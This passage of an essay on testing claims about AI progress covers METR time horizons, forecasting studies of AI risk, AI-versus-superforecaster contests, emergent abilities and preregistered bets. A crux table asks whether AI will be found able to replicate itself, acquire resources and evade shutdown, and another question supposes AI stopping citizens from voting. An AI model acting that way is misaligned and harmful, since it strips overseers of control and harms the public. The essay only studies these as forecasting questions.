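Because the formula depends only on the gap divided by the error, halving the error helps as much as waiting twice as long. METR nearly halved its error in January 2026 when it enlarged its set of tasks. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error fell from about 0.9 doublings to about 0.5, which would raise the typical ratio after 12 months from about 3 to about 18.

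The example is optimistic because it treats the starting figure of 5 hours as exact. If that figure also had an independent error of one doubling, the typical ratio would be only about 1.5 after 12 months and 5 after 24. Measuring many models over the period helps, but it doesn't remove errors that all the measurements share, such as errors from an unrepresentative set of tasks.

A researcher should therefore work out what each thesis predicts before paying for a test. If the predictions differ by less than the likely error, the researcher should wait, measure more precisely or choose another question. But if the researcher waits, a laboratory or a government may have to act on poor evidence.

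### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts agree about much of this example. Platt would regard the plateau as nearly excluded and both growth rates as still possible. Meehl would give more credit for predicting 40 hours than for predicting "more than 5". If time horizons had plateaued, a measurement of 27 hours or more would have been less than 1% likely, so the claim that they grew has passed a severe test. The same result would have been about 24% likely with 7-month doubling, so it is not a severe test of the claim that they grew faster than that.

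Mayo and Bayesians disagree about theses that someone invents after seeing the result. A doubling time of 4.9 months fits the 27-hour result exactly, so it has a higher likelihood than any of the three original theses. Mayo would say it hasn't passed a test, because its inventor chose it to fit. A Bayesian would accept that it fits best but might have given it a low probability beforehand. Bayesians therefore need an honest estimate of that earlier probability, which is hard to make after seeing the result.

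Bayesians and Mayo also disagree about whether the reason for stopping data collection affects the evidence. Suppose a believer in 4-month doubling measures one model after another and stops as soon as the evidence looks favourable. On the standard Bayesian view, the reason for stopping doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Mayo thinks stopping this way weakens the evidence, because it makes finding support more likely even if the thesis is false. Bayesians can reply that the danger is limited. However long the researcher continues, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the likelihood ratio will ever favour a false thesis over the true one by 20 to 1, provided the researcher calculates the likelihoods correctly and reports every measurement.

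Bayesians object in turn that a severe test doesn't show how much to believe a claim. If only one in 100 claims of some kind is true, and a test wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, most of the claims that pass will be false. But a likelihood ratio compares only the theses someone has thought of. Time horizons might have jumped once because of a new training technique and then stopped growing, in which case neither growth rate is right.

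In AI progress research, the likelihood ratio seems more useful for choosing a test in advance, and Mayo's questions seem more useful for examining a result someone else reports.

### Conditional trees

Researchers cannot test rival theses against each other until they find a question on which the theses differ. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies how people make predictions, looks for such questions by asking people what would change their minds.

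In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. This produced a tree in which each event makes the next more or less likely. The team turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions.

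Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about an alarming event scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen, because the forecaster expects to learn only that it didn't happen.

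McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best of these asks whether AI systems in some country will have deprived many people of basic powers, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. On average, the answer would remove 3.55% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites.

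The comparison was fairly easy to win, since forecasting sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. It also relied on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether those guesses are right. The method takes a lot of work, and the team suggests shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

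FRI also looked for questions that would divide two opposing groups. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

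For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the groups' estimates had hardly converged. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of policy responses to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

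Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows what share of the median participant's uncertainty about catastrophe each question's answer would settle.

| Question, to be settled by about 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
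| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
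| Will AI solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems? | 0.00% | 0.29% |

Each group expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. That is sensible, since those people would presumably have a reason, but it leaves the reason unspecified.

The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical sceptic at 0.2% and a typical concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would hardly move and the concerned participant would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. On average, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

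No single question explained much more of the disagreement than that. FRI didn't ask how people would respond to several answers together, so a set of questions might explain more. But a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to move very far. If they saw more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, their estimate would already have to be above 0.1%.

Questions about AI's abilities were poor tests partly because sceptics and concerned participants agreed about them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

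The mathematics question shows that an impressive result can do little to separate two views. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. Sceptics put it at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. A solution would be evidence of fast progress in mathematics, but by the participants' own estimates it should barely change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

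Conditional estimates of this kind may not be reliable. FRI asked twice about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. When the concerned participants had about ten minutes to answer, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, given such disasters, rose to 37%. When they had about an hour, the median was 17%, which was below their starting estimate. Perhaps they had come to expect that disasters would frighten governments into acting, but individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%.

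The groups also disagreed about evidence in general, with concerned participants giving more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and sceptics thinking such arguments a poor guide to the future. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this might be a side effect of the positions, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

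Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The agreed test may also be a poor one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue.

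### Indicators of short and long timelines

Some researchers write down what they would expect to see if advanced AI were close. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a blog post from early 2025, describes the slowest and fastest scenarios its author finds plausible, then looks for differences between them. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI has not drastically changed the world by 2035. In the fast one, AGI might arrive around the end of 2028, or a little sooner with several lucky breakthroughs.

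The signs of the fast scenario include:

- Reasoning models improve at tasks without clear right and wrong answers, as well as at mathematics and programming.
- Many people use AI agents for jobs that take hours, on the open internet or a company's own network.
- AI becomes much harder to trick.
- Businesses other than early adopters start to use it, because it adapts to their work as a new employee would.
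- Spending on data centres keeps growing by a similar factor each year.
- At least one new technique a year matters as much as the invention of reasoning models did.

If AGI was only a few years away, the author expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. This makes the list more useful than a predicted date for AGI alone, because people can check the signs before that date arrives. But most of the signs have no threshold. For example, two observers could easily disagree about whether OpenAI's o3 "consistently wows people".

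The items also differ in how well they separate the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI keeps improving on difficult mathematics and programming benchmarks, but it struggles with problems that have no clear answer or would take a person more than a few hours. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence for the fast scenario than they seem. The growth in METR's time horizons to well beyond a few hours is better evidence, but METR's tasks are mostly well defined, so they don't test the slow scenario's claim about problems with no clear answer.

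The author thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. Even in the slow scenario, AI makes researchers about twice as productive. So METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't rule out this scenario by itself, though a company that reached that speed in 2026 would have done so well before 2035.

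*Toward Better AI Milestones*, an earlier Second Thoughts post, describes another way an indicator can fail. Many open-source software projects publish a list of problems that anyone may fix. The share of these that an AI could fix would be a poor measure of useful ability, because as AI improves, people will use it to fix the problems it can handle, leaving those it can't. The share would then stay close to zero whether AI was advancing quickly or not at all. A reader, David Glazer, suggested instead measuring the share of completed fixes that AI had made without human help. That share should rise if AI improves, although it measures all the AI tools in use and can't show what any one new model can do.

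## Turning a thesis into a measurement

Even with a falsifiable thesis and a clear rival thesis, a researcher can get the wrong answer by picking the wrong measure, such as the share of open software problems an AI could fix.

### Operational definitions and construct validity

An operational definition is a rule that ties a vague term to a measurement anyone can repeat. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927 by arguing that a concept such as length means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Psychologists found this attractive because they can't measure anxiety directly, and AI researchers have the same difficulty with "reasoning".

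If Bridgman's view is taken literally, two methods of measurement define two different concepts, so nobody can say that one of them measures the concept badly. In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Lee Cronbach gave critics a way to make that objection with the idea of construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Researchers check this by seeing whether the scores follow the pattern they would expect if it did. For example, a test of programming ability should rank experienced programmers above beginners, and the scores shouldn't depend much on how fast people type.

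A test also needs a baseline to compare the score with and a threshold for success. Suppose an AI gets 82% on a medical exam with 100 questions. The pass mark is 60%, the average student gets 75% and the average specialist gets 90%. A researcher who chooses the baseline after seeing the score can report a success by comparing it with the pass mark, or a failure by comparing it with the specialists' average. Even the AI's lead over the average student could be luck, because the margin of error on 100 questions is about 7.5 points either way.

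### Has AI outperformed human forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They did not specify a contest or say how large a margin would count as meaningful, so any test of the prediction depends on measurements that others have designed.

The best-known measurement is ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where a crowd's bets or estimates produce a running probability, or price. Entrants may search the web and combine several models. Each forecast gets a Brier score. On market questions, the organisers subtract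 the Brier score of the market's price, so that nobody gains by answering easy questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test for this calculates the probability, called the p-value, that luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed if a system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the company Cassi AI's system, which led the group, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a gap real.

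A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. In a contest with only ten questions, almost any AI would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster, because ten questions are too few to detect most differences in skill. To demonstrate parity, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

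On market questions, Cassi's system also ranked above the median of the superforecasters' individual forecasts, which no AI had done before. The institute thinks market questions are the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while a computer has an obvious advantage at looking up past data.

The main objection concerns the human baseline. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 with little chance to update them, and that they mostly worked alone, although teams consistently beat individuals. The company sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but nobody disputes the facts. The institute also warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The AI systems and the people also answered different questions.

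Good Judgment's second complaint is that forecasters can see the market price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it may have done little more than repeat them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what pure copying would earn. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, the results for market questions in August 2026 were:

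| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better to copy the price than to adjust it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and after allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. The complaint about copying is therefore fair for most entries. It is weaker against Cassi, which scored well above what copying the price would have scored, and the superforecasters had the prices too. One of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But if everybody starts from the same good estimate, their scores will be close even if their skill differs, so showing the price makes it easier to find parity.

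Dominus's figures also show that Cassi leads the superforecasters on market questions by 0.0047 on the Brier scale. That is the gap between a forecaster who gives every event its true probability and one who is always about seven percentage points off. A lead of that size might be useful. But the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 settled questions, and their uncertainty range overlaps almost entirely with Cassi's.

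Metaculus runs live forecasting contests between AI systems and people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. A month earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had reported five AI systems in the top ten. With that many strong AI entries, one of them was fairly likely to finish first, and the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. De Neufville, a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

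A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each season.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
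| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, so the professionals' lead is no evidence that they were better, although four of the ten individually beat every bot. This comparison uses neither an old baseline nor lone forecasters, and the result is still close to parity. It is not very precise, though. In late 2024 a lead of 8.9 points was too small to rule out luck, so one season would probably not be enough to detect a five-point lead for the bots.

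Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. So far it has done about as well, so their prediction has not failed. Many of the questions also aren't geopolitical. For example, Good Judgment found one about whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

The bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, so the result is less comforting for Narayanan and Kapoor than it sounds. If they are right that the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can forecast, the bots should stop improving roughly where they are. If the limit is well above the human level, as the AI Futures Project thinks it could be, the bots should keep improving. Both views predict near-parity in 2026, so the 2026 results hardly favour either.

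The next few seasons could decide between the two views if both sides agreed on a threshold now. In 2024 a lead of about ten points was taken as evidence that people were better forecasters than bots, so the same lead should count as evidence in the other direction. A reasonable rule would be that the prediction fails if a bot team beats current professionals by ten points on geopolitical questions two seasons in a row. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment argues that this will only make the baseline more recent unless the forecasters can also work together and update their forecasts.

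### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express an AI's ability in a familiar unit instead of a percentage on an unfamiliar test. Turning test results into hours takes several steps, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR first times several software engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

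METR next fits a curve for each AI:

log(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α is the AI's ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, and time in minutes, an AI would succeed on 94% of 4-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 20% of 256-minute tasks. Its time horizon would therefore be 64 minutes at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%.

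This fit doesn't use the models' release dates, so METR found the exponential growth on its chart rather than assuming it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth.

By early 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones.

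The November update from Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks. Besides the doubling time of about 3.6 months, they report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is understandable, since paying several engineers to spend a week on the same task is expensive, but it means that the longest time horizons depend on guesses about how long people would take.

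METR also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best entry in the design task, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is improving as fast as programming.

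### Does a tenfold increase always mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting models in which that amount could vary. They divided the tasks into five groups, fitted their models on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their models predicted success better than METR's on all 12 scores they used.

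The relationship is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. An AI could therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but would need a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

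Most of the corrections affect older models, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding barely changes the figures for 2026. It matters more as a warning about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours, and another flat stretch would make a modest improvement look like a large one.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks, though its axis labels are slightly misleading.

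The human times are the other weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them in late November. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts, and leaves out people who tried and failed, who would presumably have needed longer. The tasks therefore probably take longer than their labelled times. Counting the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. Every time horizon could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's engineers were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ.

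The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress, so such an error matters a good deal for estimating what AI can do today but much less for estimating how fast it is improving.

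METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers. If so, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR recorded, and progress would be faster than the chart's slope shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

### Workplace tasks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure fails outside the laboratory. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the workplace time horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, as Faisal reports. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates come from converting each model's score on an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon, not from METR's own measurements.

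Measuring the gap at 80% success makes it look larger than it would at 50%. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If they complete 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take around three hours, their success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Putting METR's curve through those two points gives a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours. The longest 50% horizon in METR's November update is still more than ten times that, so Naam is right that the gap is large.

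Some of it may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as requested, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect AI would have an 80% time horizon of zero. METR has the same problem with very high thresholds. It observed in January that if 2% of its tasks were faulty, every model would have a 99% time horizon of zero (METR, 2026).

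The two human baselines also differ. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's figures are for work its own researchers know well. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take METR's engineers an hour or more.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's workplace time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This would be the more important finding because it concerns the rate of progress. But employees choose which tasks to give AI, and they will probably choose harder ones as it improves, which could hold down its success rate. A company could avoid this by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks.

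Other evidence supports the claim that benchmarks overstate usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

METR's chart is still good evidence that AI is improving exponentially at self-contained software tasks with checkable answers, and Naam's title is unfair. But the chart is poor evidence that an AI can take over 27 hours of somebody's job. METR's staff have raised a similar doubt about much longer tasks. They ask whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project by itself, or only with a manager's feedback. They also point out that all the tasks in their suite are self-contained, while most work that takes months involves other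 people.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The same results can look like slowing, steady or exponential progress, depending on the scale. Suppose the invented AI above, which had an α of 4.2, has two successors that each raise α by 1.4.

| Model | Success on 64-minute tasks | Ability (α) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 4.2 | 64 minutes |
| Second | 80% | 5.6 | 4.3 hours |
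| Third | 94% | 7.0 | 17 hours |

The gains in the second column shrink, those in the third are equal, and each time horizon in the fourth is four times the one before. All the columns rank the models in the same order, but anyone who claims that AI is accelerating needs a reason to prefer one column.

A dispute of this kind began in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. The claim matters for the scaling thesis because it implies that developers can't know what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it.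 It also matters for safety, since testing today's model might give no warning of dangerous abilities in the next one.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring had created many of the jumps. The tests usually gave no credit for a partly correct answer. If an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Suppose that each larger model is about ten points better at single digits:

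| Model | Correct digits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would think the ability appeared around the fifth model, although the underlying skill had improved steadily. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because on a test of 100 questions the second model would more often than not score zero.

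Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against real models in three ways. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and the improvement became smooth. In a large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score. The third test is the most convincing because it shows that the scoring can be enough to create a jump.

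The jumps still matter to someone who uses a model for accounts, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. For that person, the fifth and sixth models acquired an ability that the first three lacked. The reply is stronger on prediction, because someone who had measured accuracy on individual digits in the first four models could have forecast the sixth model's score and would not have been surprised by the jump.

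Later evidence supports this in part. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used smaller models, some trained with a thousandth of the compute, to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They could sometimes use this to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Predicting that far ahead is useful, but training compute grows by more than that in a year at the rate Epoch AI reports.

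Other results suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by prediction error instead of size. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain point and then began to improve, even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to predict even with smooth scoring, because a model's choice depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer as well as the right one, and those probabilities don't change with scale in any simple way.

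The two sides were partly using different operational definitions of "sudden". Sudden abilities are common if the word means a steep rise on the usual score, but rarer if it means a steep rise on every reasonable score. Du's results are the best candidates under the stricter definition. For anyone planning around the next model, the most useful definition is probably a third one, under which an ability is sudden if competent forecasters who have the smaller models' results fail to predict it. The forecasters have to commit to their predictions before the larger model is trained, because it is easy to find a smooth measure once the jump has happened.

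## Recording predictions before the result

Committing to a prediction in advance helps test any thesis about AI progress, because someone who already knows a result can usually find a thesis that explains it.

### What advance commitment prevents

A postdiction is an explanation that a researcher forms after seeing the data. It may be correct, and many good hypotheses begin this way. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, object to presenting postdictions as predictions, because readers then think the data tested the hypothesis, when the researcher chose the hypothesis to fit the data.

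People can do this without meaning to. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once something has happened, that one expected it all along. Someone who thought in 2021 that AI would get better at mathematics may sincerely remember expecting it to win a gold medal.

Committing to predictions in advance also makes selective reporting harder. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers have little reason to write up an idea that failed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of why reasoning models read the words "some" and "or" literally, reports that all four remedies its researchers had registered in advance failed. Those failures might have gone unreported without the registration.

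Other fields adopted preregistration after discovering how many of their results were unreliable. When psychologists repeated 100 published studies, only 36% gave a significant result in the original direction, and the effects were about half as large as in the original studies. AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration in 2025, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want them to start.

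### Preregistration, public forecasts and bets

Preregistration suits experiments because the researcher decides when to collect the data and can record the hypotheses, measures and analysis first. A public forecast is a dated statement about what will happen. A bet adds an opponent and a stake, so somebody has a reason to argue about the wording before the result is known. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet whose terms largely followed an existing question on Metaculus. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle it if the two sides couldn't.

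Readers also need to know that the prediction was recorded before the result. An outside registry can keep a dated copy, but many AI researchers keep their own. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), researchers saved each prediction with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that these are local records, so readers have to trust the timestamp. Even if a file is genuine, its author could have written several conflicting predictions and published only the one that came true.

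A usable record states the measure, the threshold, the date, the judge and what each outcome will change. The last is easy to leave out, but without it a forecaster can be wrong and carry on as before. Before running the final test for *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the researchers wrote the text they would publish if each claim failed. Of the paper's 13 claims, nine held exactly as specified, one held in part and three failed.

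Researchers can also record in advance when a test won't count. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat people fairly, accepts a hypothesis only if it succeeds in two separate runs. One of its tests uses deliberately ambiguous questions, and a model gets a score on that test only if it answers at least 80% of the clear versions correctly. This checks the auxiliary assumption that the model understands the questions, which researchers might otherwise reject to explain away a failed prediction.

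### The olympiad prediction

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry about AI risk, looked for a prediction they disagreed about. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly smooth, and Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world was close.

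Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, as the subject of a bet. Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

| Part of the record | Olympiad prediction |
|---|---|
| Measure | An AI's result on the olympiad, under the contest's time limits |
| Threshold | A gold medal |
| Date | Any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, by an AI built beforehand |
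| Probabilities | Christiano under 8%, Yudkowsky over 16% |
| Judge | None named |
| What a gold would change | Christiano would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50% |

Even this careful record left room for dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, several months after that year's contest. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had to explain that he meant an AI built before the contest. If an AI had first reached the standard that autumn, both men could have claimed to be right.

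In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which is gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Treating their probabilities as exactly 8% and 16%, the likelihood ratios are:

- if an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2
- if no AI does: 0.84 / 0.92 = 0.91

An observer who had thought the two men's views equally likely should therefore have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's after the gold, or to 48% if there had been no gold. Both men had thought a gold unlikely, and Yudkowsky's probability was only twice Christiano's, so the gold only doubled the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. If he had said 80%, the gold would have multiplied those odds by 10, but his view would have lost a lot of credibility if no AI had won. Christiano's promised changes are about the right size, since going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds and going from 30% to 50% multiplies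 them by 2.3.

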